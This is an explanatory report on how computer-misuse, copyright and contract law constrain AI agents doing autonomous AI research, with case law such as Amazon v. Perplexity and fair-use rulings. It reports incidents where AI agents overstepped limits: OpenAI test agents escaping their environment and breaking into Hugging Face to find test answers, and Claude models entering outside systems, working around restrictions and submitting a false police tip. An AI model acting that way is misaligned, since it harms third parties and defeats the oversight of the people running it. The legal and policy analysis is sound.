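# Legal and regulatory constraints on AI systems' access to data, tools and compute in autonomous research

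## What autonomous AI research needs and what the law can restrict

In autonomous research, AI agents choose, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a cloud account. AI companies now use these agents heavily for research on AI, and scientists in other fields use them too. All such research needs data, software or laboratory equipment, and computing power. Laws on computer access, copyright, privacy, licensing and exports already govern who may use many of these resources and on what terms.

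Most of those laws are older than AI agents. Legislators wrote them to keep intruders out of computers, to protect authors and patients, or to keep sensitive technology from hostile states. Some legislators have recently proposed bills that directly target the use of AI to improve AI. How much each rule matters to a project depends on which data, tools and compute the project uses.

### One research cycle

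Suppose a developer asks a group of AI agents whether a different mix of training data would make its next model better at mathematics. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, divides such work into scientists' tasks, such as choosing hypotheses and designing experiments, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code and keeping experiments running. The two kinds of task overlap in practice, but their needs differ considerably.

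The agents first read published papers and the company's records of earlier experiments, which they find with a browser and an internal search tool. This step uses compute for inference, which means running the models that do the reading. Most AI papers are free online, but an agent working on a medical question would need journal subscriptions even at this step. To form a hypothesis, the agents need little beyond what they have read and more inference.

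Next they need data. For the mathematics question, that means web text, textbooks, solved problems and perhaps practice tasks with automatic scoring. The company can make some of this itself. At Toner and colleagues' workshop, one employee of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), synthetic data still does not replace real data in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text.

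To write the code, the agents use the company's existing codebase, open-source libraries and a protected environment for running programs. They then run the experiment, which usually means training several small models on different data mixes and comparing them. This step needs many more specialised chips than writing the code. To judge the result, the agents need test questions, often a second model to grade the answers, and a person or system that can tell a real improvement from a lucky one. If the new mix performs better, the developer may use it to train the next full-sized model, which can occupy a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months.

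*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a project that gives some idea of what autonomous research costs. AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or some $22 an hour, which a small company could afford. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

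### The loop of recursive self-improvement

Once a developer has trained a better model, it can use that model as the agent in the next cycle, where the model may propose better experiments and write code with fewer bugs. The next improvement could then arrive sooner. This process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that speed up the next round, is called recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back at least to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1964.

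Much of the gain would come from software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each unit of computing. Agents can rewrite training code overnight, but they can't build a chip factory that quickly. In *When AI starts writing itself*, by the news site Transformer, Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought calls limited computing power "the strongest objection" to a runaway loop driven by software alone. But he worries that capable agents would find ways to do more with the same chips.

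Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. But progress can also compound when the loop is only partly closed. If people only choose the direction and agents do the rest, each researcher steers far more work than before. Some experts at the Georgetown workshop expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, while others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues caution that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each camp interprets the data through its own assumptions about how research works. Growth models of the loop are meant to make those assumptions explicit.

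### How much of AI research AI already does

Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who have an interest in what it shows. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of automation as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records. Claude studied how staff and agents had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, devised the scale.

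By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic's own model did the grading, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but the increase would still be large even with a fair amount of grading error, if Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

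OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts labour instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

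None of this shows directly that research is going faster. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has analysed why so much more code could come with a far smaller gain in research. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and every result needs both in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis.

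The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

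*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's public benchmarks had shown no recent speed-up as of August. This finding and METR's can both be right, since METR saw data on unreleased models and looked at one company. The most reasonable reading seems to be a moderate acceleration at Anthropic, though its size is uncertain.

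Human researchers still contribute judgement, but their advantage over models has narrowed even there. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had sent a session down an unhelpful path, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments at which the human had chosen badly, these results do not show that models have better judgement than researchers in general.

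### Whom a restriction binds

Statutes address people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither, so it cannot hold a licence, sign a contract or pay a fine. Every legal restriction therefore reaches the agent through the developer that built it, the user who set it to work, or a supplier that provides something it needs. For example, if an agent breaks a rule against copying a journal's articles in bulk, the publisher cannot sue the agent, but it may be able to sue the company that deployed it, and it can close the account used for the copying.

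A company has to turn a legal duty into a technical control, such as an account without access to certain files or a check before each action. Anthropic already uses such controls. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitoring system screened every action before the agent carried it out. The system made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. It was enforcing the company's own rules, but a company would probably have to enforce a legal rule in much the same way, and compliance would then be only as good as the screening. Because no manager can read a billion decisions, a law that depends on what a person knew or intended would be hard to apply.

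### Five forms of restriction

The mildest common restriction is a condition, which lets the work go ahead on certain terms. A hospital might release patient records to a research team provided that nobody tries to identify the patients. A permission requirement is stricter, because the work can't start until somebody agrees to it. US export controls, for example, require a company to get a government licence before it ships the most advanced AI chips to China.

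Legislators can also set a research compute cap, which would limit the share of a developer's computing power that may go to research compute, meaning experiments, AI research agents and training, rather than to serving customers. They can impose a waiting period, during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to improve later ones. They can also ban an activity, permanently or temporarily. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have announced an AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt the building of new AI data centres. Fist and colleagues, who write for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, consider such broad bans a poorly reasoned response that a political backlash against AI could produce.

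The forms of restriction overlap. A permit requirement acts as a delay if the agency takes eight months to issue the permit, and as a ban if it never issues one. The restrictions also affect different parts of the research loop. A waiting period interrupts the step in which a new model becomes the next research agent, but doesn't limit access to chips. A compute cap allows that step but reduces the compute agents have for experiments.

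### The developer's own resources and other people's

The effect of any restriction depends heavily on who controls the resource. An AI developer owns some of the resources it uses, but the rest belong to third parties, who can refuse access, charge for it or sue.

| Step | The developer's own | From third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Read the literature | Records of earlier experiments | Journals, websites |
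| Form a hypothesis | Models, past results | Very little |
| Get data | Usage logs, synthetic data, practice tasks | Web text, licensed archives, patient records |
| Write code | Codebase, coding agents | Open-source libraries |
| Run the experiment | Chips, experiment software | Rented cloud computing, outside laboratories |
| Judge the result | Grading models, internal tests | Public benchmarks, outside experts |
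| Train the next model | Chips, training code, finished datasets | Rented cloud computing, new text |

A company looking for new drugs depends on resources in the right-hand column at nearly every step. Its agents may need patient records, paywalled papers and a laboratory that will make and test the compounds, and each owner can impose terms. A developer testing a more efficient training method can rely almost entirely on resources in the middle column. A strict new rule on collecting web pages might delay the drug company by months and barely affect the developer, because the developer already has its text and has trained its current models on it.

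The dispute over how far a developer can rely on its own resources is mostly about data. Transformer cites the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that the need for real-world data will slow AI systems down however well they reason. Davidson doubts that this applies to AI research, because developers produce the relevant data themselves, chiefly examples of how people do AI research. Both could be right about different steps. Pre-training still uses text that other people wrote, so copyright and access rules can restrict it to some extent. Davidson's argument seems stronger for experiments on training methods and for practice tasks with automatic scoring.

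Ownership is also less clear-cut than a table can show. Several frontier developers rent much of their computing power, so a rule on cloud companies would affect them through their suppliers. Developers store usage logs on their own machines, but the logs contain other people's personal data, so privacy law still applies. Export controls can restrict a manufacturer's sale of chips, but they can do little once a company owns them.

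Rules on a developer's own resources would constrain research more, though much depends on which resource they cover. Restrictions that OpenAI placed on itself in the summer of 2026 are a small example. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. Computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On August 7 it restricted a single model class, Astra, to higher-security environments. In the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. One week at one company is weak evidence, but the difference makes sense because the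 first restriction affected a tool that all of the training relied on, while the second left researchers free to use the same chips for other work.

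## Unauthorised access: when an AI agent uses someone else's computer system

Research agents do part of their work on other people's computers, such as the servers that host journal websites. In many countries, the main law on such access is a computer-misuse statute, which makes it a crime to access a computer system without authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it.

In the summer of 2026, lawyers had to apply such statutes to AI agents in two very different situations. In one, Amazon wanted to keep a shopping agent out of its online store, even though Amazon customers had asked the agent to shop there. In the other, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being told to.

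### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1984 to protect government computers and machines holding national-security or financial data, and widened it in 1996. It now covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which includes nearly every computer connected to the internet. It is mainly a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it.

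*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sets out what a victim must prove under the most relevant provision. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorisation or beyond the access it had, and obtained information as a result. The victim must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The access itself must be intentional, so somebody who enters the wrong system by accident has not violated this provision.

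The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His login was valid, but his department's rules forbade such searches. The Court held that he had not violated the Act. As the law firm Ropes & Gray summarises the rule, people exceed their access when they take information from parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as restricted folders, but not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. Lawyers call this the "gates-up-or-down" test (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026). An agent that downloads articles through a valid subscription for a purpose the publisher dislikes has probably not broken the Act, but one that gets into a folder closed to its account may have.

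Public web pages have no access barrier. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping (automatically copying) such pages is not access without authorisation, so much of the reading that research agents do falls outside the Act.

An owner can also withdraw permission. Power Ventures ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it caused messages to be sent through Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop, but Power continued, and in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit held it liable for doing so. The users had agreed to share the promotion, but their consent was no longer enough once Facebook, which owned the computers, had refused. Amazon based its case on this precedent.

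### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. When a user asks for a product on Amazon.com, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to disclose in this string that an agent was using the site. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant.

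Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The district court granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. This temporary order would have kept the Assistant out of the store while the case went on. Judge Maxine Chesney thought the question was close, but she found strong evidence that the Assistant was entering password-protected accounts with the customer's permission and without Amazon's. Amazon had also spent far more than $5,000 on staff time to detect and block Comet.

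The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026). In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy calls Chesney's reasoning "a shockingly poor effort".

On August 4 a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion focuses on access, which the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed without discussion. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of it. Only the customer's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The panel did not think Perplexity could have entered through the Assistant either, because the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".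 The customer was using the tool, so in the panel's view the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

The judges also reasoned that the CFAA is a criminal statute, so courts must resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had violated it, its customers might be accomplices, and the panel doubted that Congress wanted people to face prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. Amazon's claim under Californian law failed too, although that law defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes it. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the concern that the Assistant might not pick the best price.

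MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon a rehearing on September 10 and left the ruling in place. The lawsuit is not over, since the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The panel declined to say what would follow if Perplexity exercised more control over the Assistant, or whether Amazon could sue on other grounds.

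The caution about criminal law seems sensible, but the result depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. A developer's liability might depend on whether the agent's requests pass through a customer's laptop, even if the agent makes the same choices on the same website.

### When no user directs the agent

In autonomous research there may be no customer. A developer starts a group of agents with a broad goal, and the agents decide which websites to visit. Their requests usually go directly to the website's servers from servers the developer owns or rents.

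Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, advises companies to ask who ultimately controls what the tool does and whose servers contact the website. With a developer's own research agents, the developer has ultimate control and its servers contact the website. Cooley also reads the ruling as leaving liability possible where an agent has more autonomy or communicates with a website more directly.

The panel's reasoning supports the same conclusion. If an agent is only a tool, someone must be using it, and in a developer's internal experiment that can only be the developer. So a ruling that protected one AI company could make it easier to show that another had "accessed" the sites its research agents visited.

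| How the agent works | Who probably "accessed" the website | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| In a customer's browser, on the customer's computer | The customer | How much control by the developer would change the answer |
| On the developer's servers, at a customer's request | Unsettled | Whether the customer's instruction or the developer's connection counts for more |
| On the developer's servers, for its own research | The developer | Whether anybody intended the access |

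The last row is the difficult one because the access must also be intentional. In the Amazon case, the customer asked for a product on Amazon.com, so a person clearly meant to visit that site. When a research agent chooses its own sources, perhaps nobody at the company knows that it will visit a particular computer, let alone that it is not allowed to. The developer has then accessed the computer, in the panel's sense, without intending to.

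### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards off. It had meant to keep the test environment separate from the internet, but the agents got out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the lawsuit's allegation that about 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

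Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion. Its account, published on July 16, described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

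If a person had done this deliberately, it would clearly have been a crime, because the systems were closed to outsiders and the agents entered without permission and obtained information. The agents were only trying to get a good test score, but a harmless purpose does not excuse entering a closed system, by the same logic that a bad purpose does not make permitted access a crime under *Van Buren*. However, no human intended the entry. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

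### Who had the intent?

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, distinguishes three cases by the intent of the people behind an agent. If someone tells an agent to break in, the agent is an instrument and that person has the intent. If someone gives a capable hacking agent vague instructions, a court may ask whether a break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation. If the agent does something nobody could reasonably have expected, a criminal case becomes very difficult, unless the company had ignored earlier warnings or switched off safeguards.

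OpenAI's case falls between giving vague instructions and being surprised by what its models did. It didn't ask for a break-in, but it had set its models a hacking task and removed protections. Prosecutors might argue wilful blindness, under which courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that defendants believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and stressed that recklessness is not enough. A laboratory that monitors its agents badly because it is in a hurry may be reckless without being wilfully blind.

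Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a more promising route in another CFAA provision, on reckless damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it disables safeguards on a highly capable hacking model and leaves it some connection to the outside world. Recklessness describes that conduct well, but the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. The access must therefore be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

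Their best-known precedent has the same limit. In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause the damage. But Morris wrote the program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI says it tried to keep its agents away from them.

A conviction therefore seems unlikely unless internal records show that somebody expected the agents to enter outside systems and let them continue. Politics could still make a prosecution more likely. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not change the elements of the offence.

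British law leads to much the same result. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence requires no minimum loss. The Act creates only criminal offences, so victims who want to sue need another legal basis. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI apparently lacked the necessary intent, and that the Act deals less clearly with careless design or containment. Section 3 also covers recklessly impairing a computer, but the person must still know that their act is unauthorised.

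Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause serious cyber harm. Such an offence would affect AI research far more than the current Act does, because prosecutors could examine how a laboratory set up its experiments and would not need to find an employee who intended a break-in.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

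Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it had not sued OpenAI by early October. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued on September 29, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the CDAFA, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes such access. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

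The new section rules out the defence that the agents did it, but LASST still has to prove every element of its claim, including knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. LASST alleges that the company took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later, shortly before the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI had good reason to expect more trouble inside its own network, but this does not by itself show that it knew its agents would enter someone else's.

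LASST must also show that the incident injured LASST itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The group wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. It does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took action on different legal grounds on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges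 that the company assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. His point about other laboratories may well be true, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. Bonta rejects the idea of blaming the agents. "The people who create and operate these machines need to accept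 the responsibility," he told reporters (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The penalties would be small for OpenAI. California asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, though it could count differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to be bound by court orders. The orders could matter most for research, because a judge who tells a company to end a public nuisance can in effect set terms for its experiments. The complaint cites the race towards recursive self-improvement as one reason oversight is essential.

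Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) signed a coalition's August 4 letter to the company, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court, as part of an earlier lawsuit, to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. By then OpenAI had already said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The announcement came before either LASST or California had sued, so hacking law had little direct effect on the decision, though the prospect of litigation may have played a part.

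### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic announced in late July that several Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic attributed this to a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet. It had told the models that they had no internet access. Intent to enter a particular computer is even harder to find here than in OpenAI's case, because the people who ran the tests apparently believed that the models could not reach any outside computer.

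Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes further cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

How the law applies depends on who set the restriction. If Claude got past a barrier that the website's owner had put up, the owner has at least the beginnings of a CFAA claim. If Claude disobeyed only Anthropic's instructions and visited pages open to everyone, it bypassed no barrier, and hacking law has little relevance. An AI agent can still cause harm through pages that are open to everyone. *Fortune*'s "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site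 on unsolved murders. Because a page that invites tips from the public is open to visitors, the problem is what the model submitted rather than its access to the site.

Repeated incidents also make it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. Alston & Bird's view that genuine surprise makes a criminal case difficult assumes that the same agent or model has caused no similar trouble before, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can easily claim now. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is safer but limits research, because an agent without the internet can't look up a paper or fetch a missing software library unless somebody has stored a copy for it.

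### Website rules where hacking law stops

Most websites that research agents visit are open to the public or to anyone with an account, and the CFAA gives their owners little help against unwanted automated visits. Owners can instead use requests, contracts and technical barriers.

The mildest measure is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Web developers have used the convention since 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. Under the standard, the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation, so an agent that ignores them has not passed through a closed gate in the *Van Buren* sense. The file can still be evidence that the owner objected, and it can matter for copyright in whatever the agent copies.

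Terms of service are stronger, because they can form a contract. In the hiQ case, LinkedIn could not stop the scraping with the CFAA, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. The Ninth Circuit noted in August that Amazon also remains free to regulate access through its terms for users. This remedy is awkward for a shop, which may have to act against its own customers, but not for a publisher whose subscriber is an AI developer.

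However, contracts bind only those who agree to them. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit a company from collecting public data while logged out. An agent that reads open pages without an account may likewise avoid breaching a site's terms, depending on their wording and on whether the developer accepted them elsewhere.

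Owners can also use rate limits, which cap the number of requests a visitor may make in a given time, and blocks, which refuse requests from particular addresses or programs. These work whatever the developer intended, at least until an agent finds a way round them. But the owner must be able to distinguish agents from people, which is why Amazon cared so much about the user-agent string.

A barrier may also improve the owner's legal position. Ropes & Gray thinks the CFAA protects data best when it is behind a login or similar control. If an owner blocks a developer's agents and sends a letter withdrawing permission, and the developer tells the agents to continue, the case begins to resemble *Power Ventures*, and the developer's intent is clear. Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that the Amazon ruling leaves open, including claims under the US copyright rule against circumventing access controls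 and for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with someone's property. In California, that tort requires actual harm to the computer or its operation. Thousands of agents overloading a small archive's server might cause such harm, but one agent reading slowly probably would not.

For a developer that follows the rules, rate limits may be the tightest constraint. If a journal limits each subscriber to 100 articles a day, an agent needs 100 days to download 10,000, however quickly it can read them, unless the developer negotiates a licence for bulk access.

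## Copyright and licences for data, papers and code

An agent with permission to open a journal article still copies it, because a computer cannot read a text without copying it. Copyright law governs that copy, and it lacks the intent requirement that makes hacking law hard to apply to agents. In the United States, a company that copies a protected work without permission or a legal exception infringes copyright even if it thought the copying was allowed. An innocent mistake can only reduce the damages. Courts also consider whose voluntary act made the copy, so a developer might argue that nobody at the company chose the particular article. That argument looks weak if the developer runs the agents on its own servers and told them to collect papers.

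### Where an agent makes copies

Copyright protects the wording of a paper, not the facts in it. An agent may freely use a melting point from a chemistry article, but it usually has to copy the article to find the melting point.

Downloading an article makes one copy. Building a dataset makes several more, as the agent converts files to plain text, splits them into pieces and backs them up. If the developer then gives the dataset to an outside laboratory, it also distributes the articles, which requires separate permission.

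Training loads text into memory repeatedly and may leave some of it in the model. Courts disagree about whether that makes the model a copy. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London held that an image model that stores no images is not an infringing copy. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that the models could reproduce.

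The law is least certain when an agent retrieves a passage during an experiment and puts it into the model's working context, perhaps for a few seconds. Under US law, a copy counts only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration", and in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) an appeals court held that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too short. But a careful laboratory also keeps much longer-lasting logs of what its agents read, so that people can check the results.

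### Fair use

US copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works to extract patterns. Developers instead rely on fair use, a general defence that judges assess by weighing four factors.

Judges first ask whether the copying is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose rather than replacing the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training language models on books was highly transformative. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), saw a consensus forming on this point but expected sharp disagreement on others to continue.

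The first appeals court to rule on AI training took a narrower view of fair use. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many with questions taken from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit on September 29, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the copying was not fair use. ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users. But according to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS's system wrote no text of its own, so the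 ruling does not settle whether training models like Claude or Llama is fair use.

The nature of the copied work matters less. Published, factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction, which helps anyone who copies scientific papers. This factor helped ROSS slightly, but not enough to change the result.

When judges weigh the amount copied, they ask whether the user took more than the purpose required. In the book cases, Alsup and Chhabria accepted that training needed whole books. ROSS had copied only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but it lost on this factor because it could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The same reasoning could count against an agent that downloads a whole journal because selecting the relevant papers would take longer.

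The last factor is harm to the market for the original, on which the two Californian judges disagreed. Chhabria thought that a model could flood the market with competing books, and that this would often defeat fair use. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises his view as being that training is "usually not fair use". Meta still won because the thirteen authors had no evidence of such harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports. Alsup rejected the market-flooding theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competition. The US Copyright Office had taken a middle position in May 2025, saying that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

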